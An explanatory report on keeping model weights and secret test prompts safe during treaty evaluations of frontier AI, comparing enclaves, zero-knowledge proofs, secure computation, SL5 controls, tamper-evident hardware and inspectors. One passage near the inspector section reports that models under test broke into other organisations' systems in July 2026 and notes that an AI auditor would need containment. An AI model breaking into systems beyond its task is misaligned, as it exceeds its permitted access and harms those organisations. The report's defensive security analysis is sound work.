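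Secure multi-party computation divides each secret number into pieces that look random. Suppose the evaluator wants to multiply a secret 7 by 3. It splits the 7 into 1,012 and −1,005 and gives one piece to each of two computers. Each computer multiplies its piece by 3. The results, 3,036 and −3,015, add up to 21, and neither computer has seen the 7.

Both computers know the 3 in that example, but in an evaluation it would be one of the developer's weights and would also be split into pieces. To multiply two split numbers, the computers have to exchange messages, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token. The two computers could belong to the developer and the evaluator, so this technique doesn't need a neutral host either.

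*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that both techniques add significant overhead to ordinary computing, and that communication accounts for much of it when the data is divided. Published figures for frontier-size models are scarce, so the overhead of a treaty evaluation is hard to estimate, but the timings for small models are not encouraging.

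*PrivaDE* (Wong, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol with nearly the same structure as an evaluation. One side has a secret model, the other has secret data, and together they compute a single score, in this case an estimate of how useful the data would be for training. The protocol is meant to withstand a party that breaks its rules. Many protocols assume that both parties follow the rules and only try to learn what they can, which would be a poor assumption about a rival state.

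The online part of the computation took as little as 45 seconds for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, and up to 15 minutes for models with millions of parameters. The model in the running example is a thousand to a million times larger than those.

Even these speeds required shortcuts. The model's owner can first train a smaller copy and use that instead. The protocol then tests only a sample of the data and runs only the first few layers under full cryptographic protection. The data's owner receives the weights of the middle layers in readable form, which Wong and colleagues argue is not enough to rebuild the whole model. These shortcuts might be acceptable in a market for training data, but a frontier developer is unlikely to give a rival those weights, and a smaller copy isn't the model that the agreement covers.

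Encryption also doesn't prove which model the developer ran. The evaluator would need a zero-knowledge proof as well, which would add more computation. If the model uses tools, those tools and the simulated network it attacks would also have to work on encrypted data. For now, an enclave is probably the only practical way to hide both sides' secrets at frontier scale.

| | Enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Encrypted or divided data |
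|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden while the chip is secure | Stay with the developer | Hidden from the evaluator |
| Prompts | Hidden while the chip is secure | Developer reads them | Hidden from the developer |
| Shows which model answered | Yes | Yes | Only with an added proof |
| Extra cost | 1% to 7.5% less speed in Nvidia's test | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Heavy, with no reliable figure at frontier size |
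| Main way it fails | Someone opens a chip or steals a key | The mathematics or code is wrong | The mathematics or code is wrong |

### Trusting mathematics and code

For rival states, the last row of the table is a good reason to use proofs. Each side can study the mathematics and the code at home for as long as it likes, while neither can look inside every chip. But the code is complicated. Lean's *ArkLib* warns that a soundness bug, which lets someone prove a false claim, can be catastrophic. In an evaluation, the developer could use such a bug to pass off a weaker model as the committed one.

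Anthropic tried to reduce this risk by using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve accepts honest proofs, rejects false ones and keeps the weights hidden. The release includes a slow proof checker written in Lean and a fast one written in C++. The two gave the same result on every test proof.

Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean protocol and working code, and that Anthropic doesn't promise all three match. Somebody has to compare them by hand. *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude did most of the work and that Lean proofs make up 95.2% of the published files, nearly 400 megabytes. A suspicious government wouldn't have to read all of that, since Lean checks the reasoning, but its experts would have to check that the theorems state the right things.

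Lean does not cover the program that produces the proofs. A mistake in that program can't make a correct checker accept a false claim, but it might leak information about the weights, so the risk falls mainly on the developer.

Partial verification has missed bugs before. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of its proof system, SP1 Hypercube, in Lean. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties, but only for parts of the system.

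Software is at least easier to repair than a chip. If someone finds a bug in the checking program, the developer and evaluator can correct it and recheck the saved proofs, whereas Intel can't fix its memory encryption with an update.

The mathematics is harder to test, because Lean can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions are true. 杨 reports that FlashProve relies on a hash function called BLAKE2 and avoids elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use. According to Razzaq, Anthropic says the design should also withstand quantum computers.

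In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and are not publishing their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the American standards agency.

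The government's notices on 2 December differed in tone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA, in a separate notice, described a "significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data.

The joint statement names no affected algorithm and mentions neither hash functions nor zero-knowledge proofs, so the public can't tell whether the weaknesses matter for a system like FlashProve. Enclaves aren't necessarily safer, because they also depend on cryptography. Intel and AMD use elliptic-curve signatures for their attestations, and the companies haven't said whether elliptic curves are affected.

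This secrecy would be a problem for a treaty. The US government knows what the weaknesses are, and a Chinese evaluator would have to consider whether an American developer could use them to forge a proof. Asking for two proofs based on different mathematics would help, since a forger would have to break both, but it would take more computation.

Encrypted prompts have to stay secret for longer, because a developer could store them and read them years later if someone breaks the encryption. This risk matters most for hazardous questions.

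## Turning the threat model into security requirements

An enclave, an output cap and a cryptographic proof each stop only some thieves. To choose among them, the designers of an evaluation take each attack in the threat model and write a requirement that would defeat it. Each requirement has to be specific enough for engineers to build to and an inspector to measure, such as "no more than one megabyte leaves the room during the whole test" rather than "protect the weights".

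### One test under three threat models

Take the running example, with its one terabyte of weights and 10,000 secret prompts, and change only the parties.

Two companies test the model under contract, on rented cloud machines. Neither expects the other to steal, but they worry that an engineer will leave the prompts in a log, that the log will end up in the next model's training data, or that an evaluator's login will still work months later. Their main requirement is that no readable copy of either company's secret remains after the test. A commercial enclave, logins that expire and a duty to delete everything are probably enough. A company that also fears bribed staff needs the next set of measures.

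A national regulator tests the same model on its own computers before release. It trusts the developer to obey the law, but fears a crime syndicate or a corrupt employee (OC3 on RAND's scale). Such a thief could easily afford an interposer, so the threat model now includes a bribed technician attaching one to a server. RAND's measures for SL3 fit this case well. The regulator keeps the weights on a few dedicated machines, and staff reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval. Guards sweep the premises for planted devices, and an outside team with access to the design and code tries to break in.

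Finally, two rival states test the model under a treaty. One of them hosts the chips, which puts the other's secrets in the most danger.

| | Two companies | National regulator | Rival states, one hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Careless staff and opportunistic outsiders | Crime syndicates and corrupt insiders (OC3) | The hosting state's top-priority operations (OC5) |
| Attacks in scope | Stray copies, forgotten logins, prompts that slip into training data | The same, plus stolen logins, planted devices and bribed technicians | The same, plus chip backdoors, forged attestations, side channels and entry with the guards' help |
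| Required measures | Commercial enclave, expiring logins, deletion, a contract | SL3 measures, including two independent layers of security | SL5 controls, jointly vetted chips, sealed cases or FlexHEGs, a mutually trusted data centre, inspectors |
| Readiness | Available now | Mostly available now | Inspectors now; the rest in perhaps two to five years |
| Remaining risk | Deliberate theft by the host's management | Theft by a foreign state | A chip flaw nobody found, and whatever people remember |

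Nearly every SL3 measure relies on an honest host, so the last column isn't just a stricter version of the one before it. Under a treaty, someone other than the host has to vet the staff, sweep the rooms and read the alarm logs, or check that the host has done so.

### What SL5 controls add

In 2024 RAND judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL3 for two. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

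The most detailed plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March. Its goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Thiergart also co-wrote the verification report with Scher.

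The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the machines that hold the weights form a smaller isolated network, which runs only tested and signed code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave this inner network, so even a thief who has beaten every other defence can't copy the weights in a useful time. The rooms have no windows or wireless devices, and metal shielding blocks radio signals. Power conditioning hides the chips' activity from anyone who monitors the electricity supply, which would make it much harder for the developer's code to signal to the host through the electricity meter.

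These controls mainly stop remote break-ins, eavesdropping and bulk copying. They suit a company guarding its own model, but some of them would cause trouble in a treaty evaluation.

The speed limit would do little to protect the prompts, because they are smaller than a full set of answers. Thiergart and colleagues call for other controls if a model isn't much larger than the data that has to leave, and the same reasoning applies to the prompts.

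Less obviously, screening incoming data could expose the evaluator's secret questions to the host. The draft treats all outside data as potentially hostile, explicitly including evaluation data and prompts. Software screens the data in a separate area, and people review what it flags. A test full of computer-intrusion problems would probably trigger the screening constantly, and the host's reviewers would then read the questions. The two sides would need to screen the prompts on a machine that both trust, or accept the risk that a prompt carries an attack.

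The rule on access also needs changing. It allows only people with the highest clearance to enter without an escort, and requires two of them to be present at all times. Two employees of the hosting state would satisfy that rule without protecting the visitor, so under a treaty each pair should include one person from each side.

### Chips and cases that both sides have examined

Even at SL5, the developer still has to trust the chip. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips fall short of their requirements, partly because chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Jointly vetted chips would guard against hidden backdoors and attestations forged by the chip maker. Both sides would study the design, watch the manufacturing or take samples apart, and ensure the maker keeps no copy of the keys.

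It is probably too late to check an advanced chip for tampering once it is finished. Harack and colleagues know of no way to image its tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, and no way to prove that two chips are identical. Inspecting a sample of chips would probably miss a single altered one, and one may be enough to expose the weights if it is in a machine that holds them.

The parties could instead build chips together from the start, or use older designs with larger features that inspectors can image. Older chips are slower, but an evaluation can run slowly. Generating 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each over two weeks requires only about eight tokens a second. The computer-intrusion problems would require a far higher rate, because a model may work on each one for hours.

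Cost also need not be a major obstacle. At $30,000 each, the 13 H100 chips that could hold the running example's weights would cost $390,000. A specially designed chip would cost much more to develop, but two governments could afford it. The cost would be far higher if the agreement also required every deployed copy of the model to run on vetted chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at the same unit price would cost $120 billion.

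Joint vetting would require a chip maker to show a rival country some of its most valuable trade secrets, and the documents it shared would also help an attacker look for flaws. Scher and Thiergart estimated that new chips with better security would take at least two years, including the testing needed to convince both sides that nobody had planted a backdoor.

A vetted chip is still vulnerable to an interposer, so the server also needs a case that reveals tampering or makes it slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues suggest adhesive glitter and photographs as a cheap way to identify individual chips, and the same method could seal a case. The glitter sets in a random pattern across the seam, and anyone who breaks the seal has to recreate the pattern exactly to hide the tampering. But they consider both revealing and resisting tampering very difficult against a state with plenty of time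 and money. A camera pointed at the case would help, but it could also record a screen or a keyboard, so the side whose secrets are in view should control the recording.

### FlexHEGs

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) combines a security processor with a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside one enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can encrypt whatever leaves and sign statements about what the chip has done, such as the score a model got on a test. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

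This would stop a host from attaching an interposer, because the memory is inside the enclosure. It could also simplify joint vetting. According to Harack and colleagues, the AI chip doesn't have to be one of the parts that both sides must trust. Inspectors could then concentrate on the guarantee processor, which doesn't need the newest manufacturing methods.

Whoever controls the guarantee processor poses a new threat. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could require a software update every three months or so, and block the AI chip if the update doesn't arrive. A state that controlled the updates could use one to plant a leak or shut down a rival's machines. To guard against this, the proposal allows for a group of states to approve changes jointly, and a two-week test could freeze the software instead. A dishonest host could also sabotage a test that is going badly by knocking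 the case hard enough to trigger the wiping circuit. The agreement should therefore require both sides to repeat a wiped test on another machine.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected one version of the hardware to take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. An evaluation needs only a few units, so it could skip most of the additional year. Harack and colleagues think some kinds of add-on verification hardware might take only several months of focused work.

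Those schedules may be optimistic about security. Petrie and colleagues warn that early versions may have to compromise on it. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the guarantees of every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, less than half the budget of a single OC4 operation.

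### A shared building and its inspectors

Better hardware is easier to trust if the host doesn't control the whole building. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together, for computations on data that neither side may see.

Baker and colleagues suggest dividing control of such a site between the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator supplies, guards and operates the computers, which gives it good reason to believe the score. The developer controls the outer room, where its staff block radio signals, search people on their way out, supervise the operators and limit the data that leaves, to prevent the weights from getting out.

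The arrangement protects the weights from smuggling and the score from tampering, but the prompts are less safe. Part of the developer's supervisors' job is to check the operators' screens, so the operators should never display a prompt. The computers must also stay in the building permanently or be shredded, because the evaluator could have hidden storage in them.

A shared building also gives a third state a single target, and the host country could seize it if the agreement collapsed. Loading the weights only for the test and wiping the keys afterwards would limit the damage. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but the paper still lists the plan for the neutral building as future research. Scher and Thiergart include mutually trusted data centres among the projects that states need to start early.

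Inspectors could start work much sooner. Scher and Thiergart consider physical inspections technically feasible today, though politically difficult. Inspectors can check seals, watch technicians load the secrets and make sure nobody opens a server.

Inspectors can also spy. In nuclear arms control, the inspected state's escorts accompany inspectors at all times, and an AI agreement could require the same. But escorts can't stop an inspector from remembering a clever piece of code. Baker and colleagues consider giving the most revealing work to an AI auditor, since its memory can be wiped. Models under test broke into other organisations' systems in July 2026, so the auditor would need to be contained as carefully as the model it was checking.

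### A precedent from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, in which a detector and a simple computer sit inside a closed box that shows only a green or red light.

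The host needs to know the box doesn't record or transmit the measurement, and the inspector needs to know the host hasn't rigged the light. One solution is to build several identical boxes from simple parts. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. The used box stays with the host because it has measured something secret.

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built a prototype. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to inspect warheads, so this work is better evidence for the design than for rivals' willingness to accept it. Other shared equipment has worked in practice. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty relied on a device that let the United States check the missiles leaving a Soviet facility. Harack and colleagues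 note that work on the device began years before the two countries signed the treaty.

Information barriers work best with simple electronics, but a machine that runs a trillion-parameter model is complex. An AI evaluation might therefore do better to place the barrier at the machine's output. The AI chips would run the model and grade its answers, then pass the number of solved problems to a basic processor that can send out only one number between 0 and 200. Both sides could take apart copies of that processor. It would keep the weights and prompts from leaving with the result, but it couldn't detect a falsified score or stop the host from opening the AI server.

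### Does redundancy protect secrets?

Baker and colleagues want to combine six largely independent kinds of evidence, each of which could eventually be enough to check compliance by itself. These layers of evidence are meant to catch cheating, but they can also create new ways to steal.

| Layer | How it could catch cheating | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they ran | Weights and prompts, if a chip has a flaw |
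| Network taps | Devices sample the data that passes between chips | Parts of both secrets, because the taps need readable data |
| Analog sensors | Power readings show work that nobody declared, and trusted chips repeat part of the declared work | Patterns of use, and any weights copied to the trusted chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Methods that staff describe |
| Interviews | Staff give inconsistent answers | Methods that staff describe |
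| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Anything the spies can reach |

Suppose each of the six layers has an independent 30% chance of catching a violation and a 3% chance of leaking a secret (both figures are invented). Using all six instead of one would raise the chance of catching a violation from 30% to 88%, but it would also raise the chance of at least one leak from 3% to about 17%. That added risk may be acceptable if a leak would expose a list of training runs, but not if it would expose an unreleased model.

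Network taps show the conflict most clearly. Baker and colleagues write that a tap is useful only if the chips exchange unencrypted data or someone gives the tap the key, but the SL5 draft includes encryption between chips as a control. Baker and colleagues also warn that someone could build a tap or sensor with a hidden espionage function, and they recommend simple, identical, openly published designs that both sides inspect.

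Redundancy helps secrecy when a thief has to get through every layer. The SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on each link between sites. If one has a flaw, the other still encrypts the data. A sealed case inside a guarded room works the same way. Two taps from different suppliers would make theft easier, because each would have access to the data and a thief would need to compromise only one.

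The designers should therefore ask whether each new layer has to handle the secret. A whistleblower programme doesn't need the weights, and it might reveal a plot to open the server. But a second test on separate chips, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a backup, needs another copy of the model. Even layers that protect a secret can cause trouble if there are many of them. The American government guidance behind the SL5 draft warns that varied equipment adds complexity, which can lead to setup mistakes.

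### If the rival could steal the weights anyway

All this protection, including the guarded case around the test machine, may be pointless if the rival can break into the developer's own network. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals but not capable states.

The objection is partly right. Suppose the rival has a 30% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year, and an evaluation adds a separate 5% chance. The total risk rises only to 33.5%. Spending heavily to reduce the 5% to 1% would achieve little, and the developer would do better to improve its own network first.

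But an evaluation with weak protection could easily be less secure than the developer's network. If the evaluation also carried a 30% risk, the total risk would be 51%. A thief will use the easiest route, and RAND points out that a less secure extra copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security. A hosting state wouldn't have to break in, since the copy would already be in its building, and it would run less risk of getting caught.

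A sensible minimum requirement is that an evaluation should never be the easiest way to steal a secret. Stealing model weights through the evaluation should require at least as many resources from the rival, and carry at least as much risk of detection, as stealing them from the developer. The same red team could estimate the resources and risk for both routes.

This standard should rise as the developer's security improves. If the developer reached SL5 and cut its own risk to 5%, an evaluation that added another 5% would nearly double the total risk. A protocol that was good enough in 2026 might then be the weakest point in 2029.

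The security standard also differs for each secret. RAND's report on algorithmic insights says training methods are harder to protect than weights because many people know them, so a rival may have easier ways to get them than through an evaluation. An evaluator can keep its 20 megabytes of prompts on a disconnected computer in a safe, and the test may be the only time they leave it. The test therefore has to protect the prompts even if the developer's own security is weak.

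### Testing and revising the requirements

A protocol's designers can miss ways to break it, so others should try before anyone trusts it. Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilots, then having some of the world's best attackers try to defeat the equipment, and only then mass-producing it. Intelligence agencies could take part in the testing, or states could hold an international competition.

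The attackers can practise on a terabyte of random numbers and 10,000 worthless prompts. They should get the full design, physical access to the machine and help from someone playing an insider, because a hosting state would have all of these. The prizes also need to be large. Baker and colleagues found that hardware companies rarely offered more than $100,000 for a flaw, even a critical one, and a state that values the weights at $5 billion could easily pay more.

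An intelligence agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret and use it later. If both countries' tests used identical equipment, the agency would have less reason to do this, because an unreported flaw would leave its own country exposed too. Shih and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. Joint attack tests would be a good first project for such research.

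Passing such tests is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. In the earlier theft calculation, stealing the weights was no longer worthwhile once the chance of success fell below 6%. To be 95% confident that the chance is below 6%, the designers would need to see 49 independent attacks fail, all by teams as capable as the rival, and they are unlikely to find that many teams. A test by ten professionals over three months can support a claim about OC3, but a claim about OC5 will always depend partly on judgement.

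The designers should then write down what the protocol doesn't protect against. Each exclusion should name the attack, the party that could carry it out, the secret it would expose and the side accepting the risk. For the treaty test, one exclusion might read: "A flaw that neither side has found in the AI chip could give the host the weights. The developer accepts this risk for models already released publicly." The developer could then see that it shouldn't bring an unreleased model.

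Threat models also go out of date. The agreement should require a review at least once a year, and before the next test if any of these things happen:

- Someone publishes an attack on a chip, case or algorithm that the protocol uses.
- A new AI model makes attacks much cheaper or easier.
- The host, the chip supplier or an important contractor changes.
- A developer submits a more valuable model than the protocol covers.
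- Scores on old and new questions differ suspiciously.
- A seal breaks, a key goes missing or a machine wipes itself without explanation.

Either side should be able to suspend testing when one of these happens, but resuming it should require both to agree. A state that wants to avoid a test could abuse this power by citing one alarming report after another. The agreement could therefore limit each suspension to 30 days, followed by a smaller test that exposes less. For example, the developer might keep the weights on its own premises and have the model answer a few hundred questions that the evaluator is willing to reveal.
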